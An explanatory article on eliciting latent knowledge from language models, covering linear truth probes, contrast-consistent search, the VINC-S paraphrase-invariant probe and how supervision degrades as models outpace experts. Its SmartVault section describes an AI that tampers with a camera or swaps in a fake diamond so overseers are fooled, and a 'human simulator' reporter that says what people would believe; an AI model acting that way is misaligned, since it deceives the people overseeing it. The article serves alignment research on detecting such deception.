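# Eliciting latent knowledge from more capable language models: paraphrase invariance, supervision and how they might scale

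## The problem of reading what a language model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is a research problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. The aim is to obtain information that a model holds internally, whether or not its answers express it. Most recent work deals with language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text in large collections of writing. This training rewards likely text, which is sometimes false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people can pick up their misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings can produce errors the raters fail to notice. They attribute these errors to the training objective rather than to a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix the problem.

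The hope is that a model's internal computations track the truth more closely than its answers do.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-2 7B, a fairly small open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The activations at the last token of a statement depend on all the text up to that point, so they are a natural place to look for a sign of whether the statement is true.

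The simplest instrument for looking is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Geometrically, it measures how far the activations lie along one direction. To turn the score into a probability, Burns and colleagues pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

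Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations on statement $x$, $\theta$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant. The result $p(x)$ is the probe's credence, or degree of belief, in the statement.

Many probes work on contrast pairs, such as the question "Are cats mammals?" completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts differ only in their last word and in whether they are true. Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This should remove most of the effect of the word and leave the effect of the truth.

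In a toy example, a model has only two activations per token, and a probe has weights $(1, -0.5)$ and no constant.

| Text | Correct answer? | Activations | Score | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | yes | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Are cats mammals? No | no | (−1.0, 1.0) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Is 22+59=237? No | yes | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | no | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

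The two credences about cats add up to 1, as credences in a statement and its opposite should. The two about the sum add up to 1.17, and the probe also gets that question wrong. The usual overall measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The correct text scores higher in three of the table's four pairings of a correct text with an incorrect one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe can tell true statements from false ones but tends to score the false ones higher. Because only the order of the scores counts, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 with credences that are all far too high.

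In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose activations hold the right answer even when the models give the wrong one. They trained existing models further to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. They then fitted probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and applied them to hard questions in Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's errors had an average AUROC of 0.53 on the true answers, and a probe with full access to the truth in Alice's contexts had 0.87. The best transferred probe recovered 75% of the difference, for an AUROC a little under 0.8. However, the extra training changed the models only lightly, and a model that acquired its errors during ordinary training might store its knowledge differently.

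### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, gave the problem its name and its best-known formulation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's many actuators. The AI contains a predictor that forecasts what the security camera will show if a planned sequence of actions is carried out. The AI searches through plans, people judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

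A plan can look good on video because it keeps the diamond safe, or because it puts a fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens. People watching the video can't tell the difference. But the predictor must represent it in some form, since it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering. In this discussion, saying that a model "knows" something means that it represents it in this way, whether or not it has a mind.

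Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. The developers then hope it will keep answering honestly when the scenes become too complicated for people to follow.

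Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what sits at every point in space, the direct translator scans those points for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* ignores most of what the predictor has computed and works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, the only information a person would have. The two give the same answers on easy scenes, but when tampering is undetectable, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that all is well.

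When the labels are correct, training can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because both have the same error on every labelled example. Labelling mistakes make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 2% of the training scenes, the direct translator disagrees with the labels 2% of the time, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and always agrees. Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside for most of their report because they were already worried by the tie.

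ARC looks for a training strategy that works in the worst case, and rejects any strategy for which it can describe a plausible failure. Such a counterexample proves that honest reporting isn't guaranteed, but doesn't show how often real training would produce a simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That mapping could turn out to be easy or hard in practice. Burns and colleagues treat the same problem as an empirical one that researchers can make progress on with existing models.

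A linear probe is a very small reporter and can fail in the same way. One direction in a model's activations might track what the model has computed to be true, and another might track what people would say is true. Both directions would score perfectly on questions that people answer correctly.

### Elicitation with labels and without

Supervised elicitation trains a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and searches the model's activations for a direction with some property that truth must have, such as negation consistency, the requirement that a statement and its negation receive opposite credences. Burns and colleagues built the first prominent unsupervised method, which answered 71% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. A supervised probe on the same activations reached 84%.

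A consistency requirement can pick out a direction without determining which end of it means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored their probe under both readings and kept the better one, which amounts to one bit of supervision. Collin Burns also does not count methods that simply read off a model's ordinary answers as unsupervised, even though nobody labelled anything to produce those answers, because they are largely predictions of what people would write.

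As long as people can check the answers, training a probe with labels works better than training it without them, and the 13-point difference above is about what one would expect. Once the model is more capable than its supervisors, they can label only the easier questions, so a supervised probe has to generalize from questions people can answer to questions they can't. Some of their labels will also be wrong, which makes training more likely to produce the human simulator. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe must keep working when the model stops being truthful, a change that its training examples may not include.

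Burns's general argument for unsupervised methods starts from the fact that people can answer today's questions but not those that only a superhuman model could answer. A supervised method uses people's answers, so its success today depends on something that will not be available for those harder questions. An unsupervised method takes in activations and a consistency requirement, and its procedure doesn't depend on whether a person could have answered. Researchers can therefore test it on questions with known answers, using the answers only for grading, and treat the result as some evidence about how it would perform on questions whose answers nobody knows. This also eases a practical difficulty that Mallen and colleagues point out, which is that nobody can grade an experiment on questions that experts can't answer.

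The argument is good about the procedure but weaker about the models, because the same procedure can give different results if stronger models organise their activations differently. Burns allows that today's models may represent little more than what a person would say is true. There is also a direction for his method to find only if the model can judge the statement and does so while processing the text. Human labels still have an indirect influence, because researchers decide which unsupervised methods to keep by how well they score on questions that people can answer. That selection could favour methods that find human opinion.

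Supervised methods could still work. A probe trained on easy questions may generalize to hard ones, as the 75% result in the Bob experiment suggests, and it could generalize better in models that represent truth more cleanly.

### Supervisors in autumn 2026

For several years the model that knows more than its supervisors was a thought experiment. In some fields it is now an ordinary event.

3-SAT is the task of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true by some choice of values for its $n$ variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for this task needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$ greater than zero. Theorists derived many results from it. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version in Lean,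 a language in which a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) mentions simpler proofs that human researchers posted soon afterwards. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The paper's page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

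Suppose someone had been collecting labels for a truth probe that September, and the list included the statement "3-SAT has an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$". A complexity theorist would probably have marked it false or left it blank, on reasonable but weak grounds. Bill Gasarch gives his reasons for believing other hardness conjectures of this kind in a two-year-old draft that he posted in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason is that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which he notes is not mathematical evidence.

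The case doesn't show that a probe would have done better than the theorist. The model worked out the answer over millions of tokens, and its activations when it first read the statement alone may not have favored either answer. Mathematics is also the easiest setting for this problem because a proof checker can replace the supervisor, while elicitation matters most for questions that have no such checker.

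Physics is closer to ordinary labelling. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right. Specialists supplied the problems, but after the final runs the team found that two of them did not fully specify their conventions, and its grading key allows for the different choices the agents made. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found more serious faults in widely used physics benchmarks, including wrong official answers. Their team of physicists audited the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose questions come from domain experts, and concentrated on questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. They removed 86 of the 202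 questions as defective, and the model's score rose from 47% on the full set to 79% on the rest. Some of the defective questions were only ambiguous or left out an assumption. But where the official answer was wrong, a probe that tracked the truth would have been marked wrong, and training on those answers would have pushed the probe toward the experts' mistakes.

### Which mechanisms should gain from capability

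If labels get worse as models improve, it matters whether other ways of eliciting knowledge get better, and some researchers expect at least one of them to. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a probe called VINC-S that also uses paraphrase invariance, the requirement that statements with the same meaning receive the same credence. The requirement helped very little, but the group thought it worth trying again because the rationale for it seemed more likely to hold in more capable models. Other researchers could say the same about negation consistency, human labels on easy questions, or labels that the model produces for itself. Each of these claims needs its own argument, because anyone could make the same prediction about any method that doesn't work yet.

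Higher probe scores on stronger models do not show that a mechanism gains from capability in the sense that matters here, because a stronger model knows more and almost any probe will do better on it. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.70 on a weak model and 0.75 on a strong one, while a probe with perfect labels would reach 0.80 and 0.95 respectively. Measured from the guessing level of 0.5, the share of the available knowledge that the probe recovers has fallen from 67% to 56%, and the probe misses more of what the model knows. A mechanism gains from capability in the relevant sense if this share rises as models improve, on questions that whoever supplied the labels could not answer. The open questions are which mechanisms have a good reason to behave that way, and which experiments could show whether they do.

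## A probe that combines consistency, paraphrases and labels

VINC-S scores each direction in a model's activations on four properties: how widely statements spread along it, whether a statement and its negation fall on opposite sides, whether paraphrases fall close together, and whether it separates statements people labelled true from those they labelled false. The probe uses the direction with the highest weighted total. EleutherAI started the project in spring 2023 as a follow-up to the method of Burns and colleagues, whose results could vary a lot between training runs.

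### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). Let $h^+$ stand for a model's activations on the "Yes" text of a question and $h^-$ for its activations on the "No" text, after subtracting the average of each group. CCS trains a linear probe to turn them into credences $p^+$ and $p^-$. It does so by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the credences get worse:

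$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ + p^- - 1\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two credences add up to 1. Used alone, it has a useless solution: giving every text a credence of 0.5. The confidence loss rules out that solution because it is zero only if at least one of the two credences is zero. Used alone, the confidence loss also has a useless solution, a credence of 0 for every text, which the consistency loss rules out. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false.

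The table gives the losses for several pairs of credences. The third and fourth rows are for the questions about cats and the sum 22+59 from the earlier toy example.

| Credence in "Yes" | Credence in "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
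| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show opposite answers with the same loss, so the loss does not favour the correct one. A probe that answered "Yes" to every question would also have a loss of zero. Subtracting the group averages prevents this, because afterwards the "Yes" texts no longer score higher than the "No" texts, on average, along any direction.

The confidence loss also slightly favors lower credences. Credences of 0.9 and 0 are as far from summing to 1 as credences of 1 and 0.1, but the total loss is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this bias with a symmetrical version, which is also zero when either credence is 1.

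To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule simplifies to

$$\theta^\top (h^+ - h^-) > 0$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's weights. The constant cancels, and so does everything the two texts have in common. True and false statements therefore don't have to form two separate groups. It is enough that the true member of each pair lies further along the direction than the false one.

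Fry and colleagues also recommend that researchers stop reading the outputs of CCS as probabilities. They tested CCS on yes/no questions with UnifiedQA, a model with an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that produces the answer. The probe was far more confident on the encoder's activations than on the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder.

The confidence loss does more than block the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2 7B with each loss separately, on five datasets where full CCS reaches 87% to 100%. With the consistency loss alone, average accuracy was between 60% and 70%. They then ruled out the 0.5 solution by other means: they fixed the length of the weight vector so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and they removed directions along which the training activations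 didn't vary at all. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 74%. With the confidence loss alone it was between 81% and 100%. (The solution with every credence at 0 wasn't available to these probes. They had no constant, and scores on centred activations average zero.)

A probe can easily be consistent along a direction where activations hardly vary. All the scores there are close to zero, so all the credences are close to 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards high-variance directions, where opposite scores are less likely to be an accident. Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be judged relative to how much the activations vary. They also warn that the confidence loss favours high-variance directions even when the feature of interest doesn't lie along one.

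### The principal component of the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, contrastive representation clustering (CRC). It subtracts the activations of each "No" text from those of the matching "Yes" text and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. It answers each question according to whether the difference is above or below zero along that direction. CRC uses no credences or consistency loss, yet it answered 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, takes this as evidence that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and its loss adds little.

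It isn't obvious why the direction of greatest variance should have anything to do with truth. EleutherAI's explanation starts from a textbook identity. Let $A$ be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and $B$ the score of the matching "No" text. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}_{\text{variance}} \; \underbrace{-\,2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

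The covariance is positive when $A$ and $B$ tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A direction that gives statements and their negations opposite scores has a negative covariance, so subtracting the covariance increases the objective. The next table shows three directions with the same variance, each scored on four questions.

| What the direction tracks | "Yes" scores | "No" scores | Var(A) + Var(B) | −2Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) |
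|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated noise | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The question's topic | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Choosing the direction with the largest Var(A − B) selects truth, although no step explicitly uses negation. Emmons credits the decomposition of Var(A − B) into variances and a covariance to Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, and matches these parts to the two CCS losses. The variances correspond to confidence, since they are large when scores are far from zero, and the covariance corresponds to consistency.

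For activations with thousands of numbers, the same identity holds with matrices. Let $w$ be a direction of length 1, and let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be tables that hold the activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts. CRC finds the $w$ that maximises

$$w^\top\left[\mathrm{Cov}(H^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(H^-)\right]w \;-\; w^\top\left[\mathrm{Cov}(H^+, H^-) + \mathrm{Cov}(H^-, H^+)\right]w$$

A covariance matrix records how each pair of activations varies together, and multiplying it by $w$ on both sides gives the variance of the scores along $w$. The second bracket similarly gives the covariance between the "Yes" and "No" scores.

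CRC adds variance and consistency with equal weight, so its top direction can have high variance without being very consistent. Schouten and Bloem found cases where this seems to have happened. When they read the activations at the full stop that ends each text, CRC's accuracy was only 56%, 51% and 53% on three datasets where CCS typically scored over 90%. The activations contained a good direction, but it was the fourth principal component on one dataset and the second on the other two. When they dropped the variances and kept only the cross-covariances, accuracy rose to 93%, 99% and 93%.

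Fry and colleagues made the balance between variance and consistency adjustable. Their loss rewards distance between the members of a pair and penalises the size of their sum, with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for the trade-off. Expanding the squares shows that this is equivalent to weighting variance by $1 - 2\lambda$ and consistency by 1, so $\lambda = 0$ is CRC and $\lambda = 0.5$ drops variance. With the best setting for each case, average accuracy over five datasets was 75.6%, compared with 73.1% for the principal component and 71.1% for CCS. However, they needed labels to find the best setting, so the comparison with unsupervised methods isn't fair.

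### Paraphrases

EleutherAI's main addition is paraphrase invariance, which means that the probe should give the same answer when a statement is reworded. The group compares rewording a statement to cropping or tilting a photograph, which changes how the image looks but not what it shows. Image classifiers had improved when trained to give the same answer on altered copies of an image, whether all or only a few of the training images were labeled, and the group expected truth probes to improve in a similar way.

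The data now consist of $n$ propositions with $k$ paraphrases each. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one paraphrase cluster, and their negations form a matching cluster. Let $H_i^+$ hold the activations of the paraphrases of proposition $i$ and $H_i^-$ those of its negations. The invariance matrix is

$$A_{\text{inv}} = -\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(H_i^+) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(H_i^-)\right]$$

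so $w^\top A_{\text{inv}} w$ is minus the average variance of scores within a cluster. It can never be positive, and it is zero when all paraphrases of each statement score the same. Suppose three paraphrases score 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 along one direction and 0, 1 and 2 along another. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 0.03 along the first direction and 0.67 along the other, and the penalty is 25 times as large.

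As with consistency, a direction can satisfy this requirement trivially: if activations don't vary along it, every input gets the same score, including paraphrases. The penalty therefore has to be combined with a reward for variance.

That reward has to leave out variation due to wording, or the two terms would partly cancel. EleutherAI therefore computes variance and consistency from centroids. The centroid of a cluster is the average of its activations:

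$$\bar h_i^+ = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{ij}^+, \qquad \bar h_i^- = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{ij}^-$$

Stacking the centroids into tables $\bar H^+$ and $\bar H^-$ gives the two matrices that CRC already used, now with one row for each proposition:

$$A_{\text{conf}} = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar H^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar H^-), \qquad A_{\text{cons}} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\bar H^+, \bar H^-) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar H^-, \bar H^+)$$

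The total variance of the "Yes" scores along a direction is the variance between centroids plus the average variance within clusters, and the same is true of the "No" scores. CRC on the individual texts rewards both parts, whereas VINC-S rewards the variance between centroids and penalises the variance within clusters.

### Labels

Where trusted labels exist, VINC-S can use them through two averages, the mean activations of true statements, $\bar h_T$, and of false ones, $\bar h_F$. The label matrix $A_{\text{sup}}$ is the covariance matrix of just these two points, and up to a constant factor it gives

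$$w^\top A_{\text{sup}}\, w \;\propto\; \left[w^\top(\bar h_T - \bar h_F)\right]^2$$

This is the squared distance between the two averages along $w$. It is largest when $w$ points from one average to the other, which is the direction of a difference-in-means probe, and zero when $w$ is perpendicular to that direction. The matrix is rank-one, meaning that it contains a single direction.

The label term uses only averages, so it is fairly robust to careless mistakes. If people mislabel a random 2% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones, the distance between the two averages shrinks by 4%, but the direction of the line between them doesn't change. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if people mislabel the statements that share some misleading feature, the averages shift along that feature and the direction tilts towards it.

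### Finding the best direction

VINC-S adds up the four matrices with weights that are zero or positive, and looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises

$$S(w) = w^\top A\, w, \qquad A = \alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \delta A_{\text{sup}}$$

The length of $w$ has to be fixed because doubling it would quadruple the score without changing the direction. Several of the probes above are special cases of this formula. Those with an invariance weight of zero use a single phrasing of each question.

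| Probe | Variance α | Invariance β | Consistency γ | Labels δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-covariances only (Schouten and Bloem) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjustable balance (Fry and colleagues) | 1 − 2λ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The solution comes from linear algebra. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning it, so that $Av = \lambda v$, and the stretching factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with Fry and colleagues' setting.) A symmetric matrix such as $A$ has a full set of eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ at right angles to one another. Any direction of length 1 is a mixture $w = c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + \dots$ whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and its score is

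$$S(w) = c_1^2\lambda_1 + c_2^2\lambda_2 + \dots$$

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with that eigenvalue.

"Largest" means most positive. In ordinary principal component analysis no eigenvalue is negative, so software can look for the one with the greatest magnitude. In VINC-S the paraphrase penalty is always zero or negative, and the consistency term can be negative too. With unit weights, a direction with variance 1, consistency −1 and within-cluster variance 5 would have a score of −5. If that direction were an eigenvector and the best direction had an eigenvalue of 3.4, a search by magnitude would return the first direction, which depends most on wording.

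The solution is exact, so unlike CCS, it doesn't depend on a random starting point. When Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 starting points on one dataset, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Finding the exact solution also takes little compute. For Llama-2 7B, the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 17 million entries, regardless of the number of statements, and a standard algorithm finds the top eigenvector without computing the rest.

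The other eigenvectors can show when something has gone wrong. Schouten and Bloem looked at COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects on which probes usually do no better than guessing. Their method, the variant with only cross-covariances, produced two eigenvalues that stood out. The top eigenvector tracked how unpleasant an answer was. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second eigenvector picked the sensible answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best CCS run. A paraphrase penalty probably wouldn't have lowered the top direction's rank, since going hungry is unpleasant however it is phrased.

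### An example with two directions

Suppose a model's activations contain one direction that tracks truth and another that tracks how naturally the answer follows from the phrasing of the question. "Yes" sounds natural after some phrasings and "No" after others, so the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question often get opposite scores on the second direction too. In this example, the weights on variance and consistency are both 1 and there are no labels.

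| | Truth direction | Wording-bound direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Consistency | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Within-cluster variance | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Total without the penalty | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Total with penalty weight 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Without the penalty, the wording-bound direction ranks above the truth direction, 4.5 to 3.8, because its larger variance makes up for its lower consistency. If the "Yes" and "No" scores have equal variance, their correlation is −0.9 along the truth direction and only −0.5 along the wording-bound direction. A penalty with weight 1 subtracts 1.5 points from the wording-bound direction and only 0.4 from the truth direction, which then ranks higher, 3.4 to 3.0. The truth direction ranks higher at any weight above about 0.64.

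The margin is small and depends on an arbitrary scale. If activations along the wording-bound direction were 7% larger, all three of its quantities would grow by about 14% and it would again score higher, by 3.43 to 3.4. Burns and colleagues point out that a network's later layers can compensate for such a change in scale, leaving its behaviour exactly the same. A direction's variance is therefore somewhat arbitrary, which is a weakness of every method in this family that adds variances instead of comparing them as ratios.

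The example also assumes that the two directions are themselves eigenvectors. In general the matrix has a cross term that links them. With a cross term of 0.5, the matrix restricted to these two directions would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.4 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 3.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its top eigenvalue is 3.74, and the eigenvector is a mixture of truth and wording, 34 degrees away from the truth direction. So even when the penalty puts truth ahead of wording, the resulting probe can still respond to phrasing. A larger penalty weight would widen the gap between truth and wording and reduce the tilt if the cross term stayed the same.

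The paraphrase penalty can't help a probe distinguish truth from a feature that is equally stable under rewording. One such feature is whether most people believe a claim, which hardly depends on the claim's wording. The consistency term doesn't rule this feature out either, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy negation consistency.

### From a direction to an answer

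Every term in the formula is quadratic, so $w$ and $-w$ have the same score. Even the label term uses the squared distance between the true and false averages, which doesn't depend on which average is which. The formula therefore doesn't determine the probe's sign, and neither does CCS. EleutherAI chooses the sign by computing the AUROC on some labelled examples and keeping the orientation with the higher value. This takes very few labels if the probe is good, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.52 could easily end up the wrong way round. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) published *CCS-Lib*, a software package whose default probe is a label-free version of VINC-S. It deals with the sign problem in CCS by fitting a scale factor and a shift to the probe's scores.

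Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose a probe puts two statements in opposite groups. One must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "both are true" is false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the probe still works on them.

Templates cause a different problem. Every "Yes" text shares a word, and every text that uses the same paraphrase template shares a phrasing, which can produce large variance unrelated to truth. Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average activations from the activations in that group. EleutherAI uses a procedure called LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) to erase information about which member of a contrast pair a text is and which paraphrase template it uses. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can beat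 a constant guess at telling groups apart if and only if all the groups have the same average activations. (Classifiers are judged by average loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.) LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the group, and undoes the rescaling. Among all linear methods that equalise the averages, it changes the activations least. Unlike subtraction, it applies one formula to every text and doesn't need to know which template the text came from.

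*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when groups have equal averages, nonlinear classifiers may still recover the group, and some linear scores stay informative when measured by AUROC. For instance, four texts from one template might score −1, −1, −1 and 3 while four from another all score 0. Both averages are 0, but a random text from the second template scores higher than a random text from the first 75% of the time.

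A more serious problem arises when features combine. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, attached one random word to half of a set of film-review questions and a different word to the other half. Suppose that the "positive" and "negative" versions of a question differ by 3 along some direction with one word and by 1 with the other. Subtracting the average difference of 2 leaves +1 and −1. This remainder resembles the signal an unsupervised probe uses to find truth, since it gives the two versions of each question opposite scores and splits the questions into two groups, but it depends only on which word is present. On the model Mistral-7B, accuracy fell to 53% for CCS and 51% for CRC. Laurito and colleagues then grouped the pairs of versions by similar average activations and normalised each group separately, which raised accuracy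 to 77% for CCS and 81% for CRC.

LEACE has the same problem if it erases the answer word and the template as two separate labels, because it then equalises the averages for each label but not for each combination of the two. The paraphrase penalty solves part of this problem. When the unwanted difference varies between templates, paraphrases of one statement get different scores, and the direction is penalised. The penalty has no effect when the difference depends on something that every paraphrase of a question shares, such as a random word that stays attached to the question in every rewording.

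The last step is to combine scores at test time. For each question EleutherAI takes the difference between the "Yes" score and the "No" score and averages it over all the paraphrases:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w^\top\left(h_{ij}^+ - h_{ij}^-\right) = w^\top\left(\bar h_i^+ - \bar h_i^-\right)$$

If three paraphrases give differences of 2.0, −0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1.0 and the answer is "Yes", although the second phrasing alone would have given "No". EleutherAI reports that combining scores has a large effect on performance, and that a probe often does badly without at least taking the difference within each pair. Taking the difference removes whatever the two texts share, such as the topic, and averaging reduces noise that varies between phrasings.

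As the right-hand side of the formula shows, the result is the same as scoring the difference between centroids. With equal weights on variance and consistency, VINC-S therefore already maximises the variance of the score it uses at test time. Averaging mostly cancels the variation that the paraphrase penalty acts on, so reducing noise in the final answers is a weak reason for the penalty. The penalty is mainly useful if it changes which direction VINC-S selects, as it does in the two-direction example. That depends on whether the model represents truth in a way that varies less with wording than the other features VINC-S could select.

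## Why paraphrase invariance might work better in stronger models

EleutherAI found that paraphrase invariance helped its probe very little, and doesn't explain why the rationale for it should be more likely to hold in more capable models. The group does describe a logically consistent person, who would give a statement roughly the same credence however it was worded. Presumably a stronger model would resemble such a person more closely than a weak one does.

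On that basis, the argument might run as follows. This is a reconstruction, and EleutherAI might put it differently.

1. Stronger models assign steadier credences to a claim across different wordings.
2. The other features that a probe could mistake for truth stay tied to wording.
3. So in stronger models the penalty costs the truth direction little and its rivals a lot, which makes the probe more likely to select truth.

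Both premises are plausible. A model that predicts text well has to detect when two sentences make the same claim, since similar text can follow either one. But the next word also depends on phrasing, so even a very capable model needs some features that track phrasing. For example, a feature that tracks how natural "Yes" would sound has to change with the phrasing to be useful for prediction.

### The example with a stronger model

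In the earlier example, the truth direction's variance and consistency add up to 3.8, and its within-cluster variance is 0.4. For the wording-bound direction, these figures are 4.5 and 1.5. We can add a third direction that tracks what people believe, with a variance of 2.2, a consistency of 1.9 and a within-cluster variance of 0.4. The table shows how the totals change as the model becomes less sensitive to wording, with a penalty weight of 1.

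| Within-cluster variance | Truth | Wording-bound | What people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Truth falls to 0.1, the others don't change | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| All three fall by half | 3.6 | 3.75 | 3.9 |
| All three fall to 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

If truth becomes steadier and the wording-bound direction doesn't, truth's lead grows from 0.4 to 0.7, and the probe mixes in less of the wording-bound feature. With only these two directions and the cross term of 0.5 from the earlier example, the top eigenvector would lie 28 degrees from the truth direction instead of 34.

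If the wording-bound direction also becomes steadier, it can overtake the truth direction. With both at 0.1, the wording-bound direction scores 4.4 and the truth direction scores 3.7, even though the model has become more stable in every respect. Changing the penalty weight cannot reverse this, because the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount.

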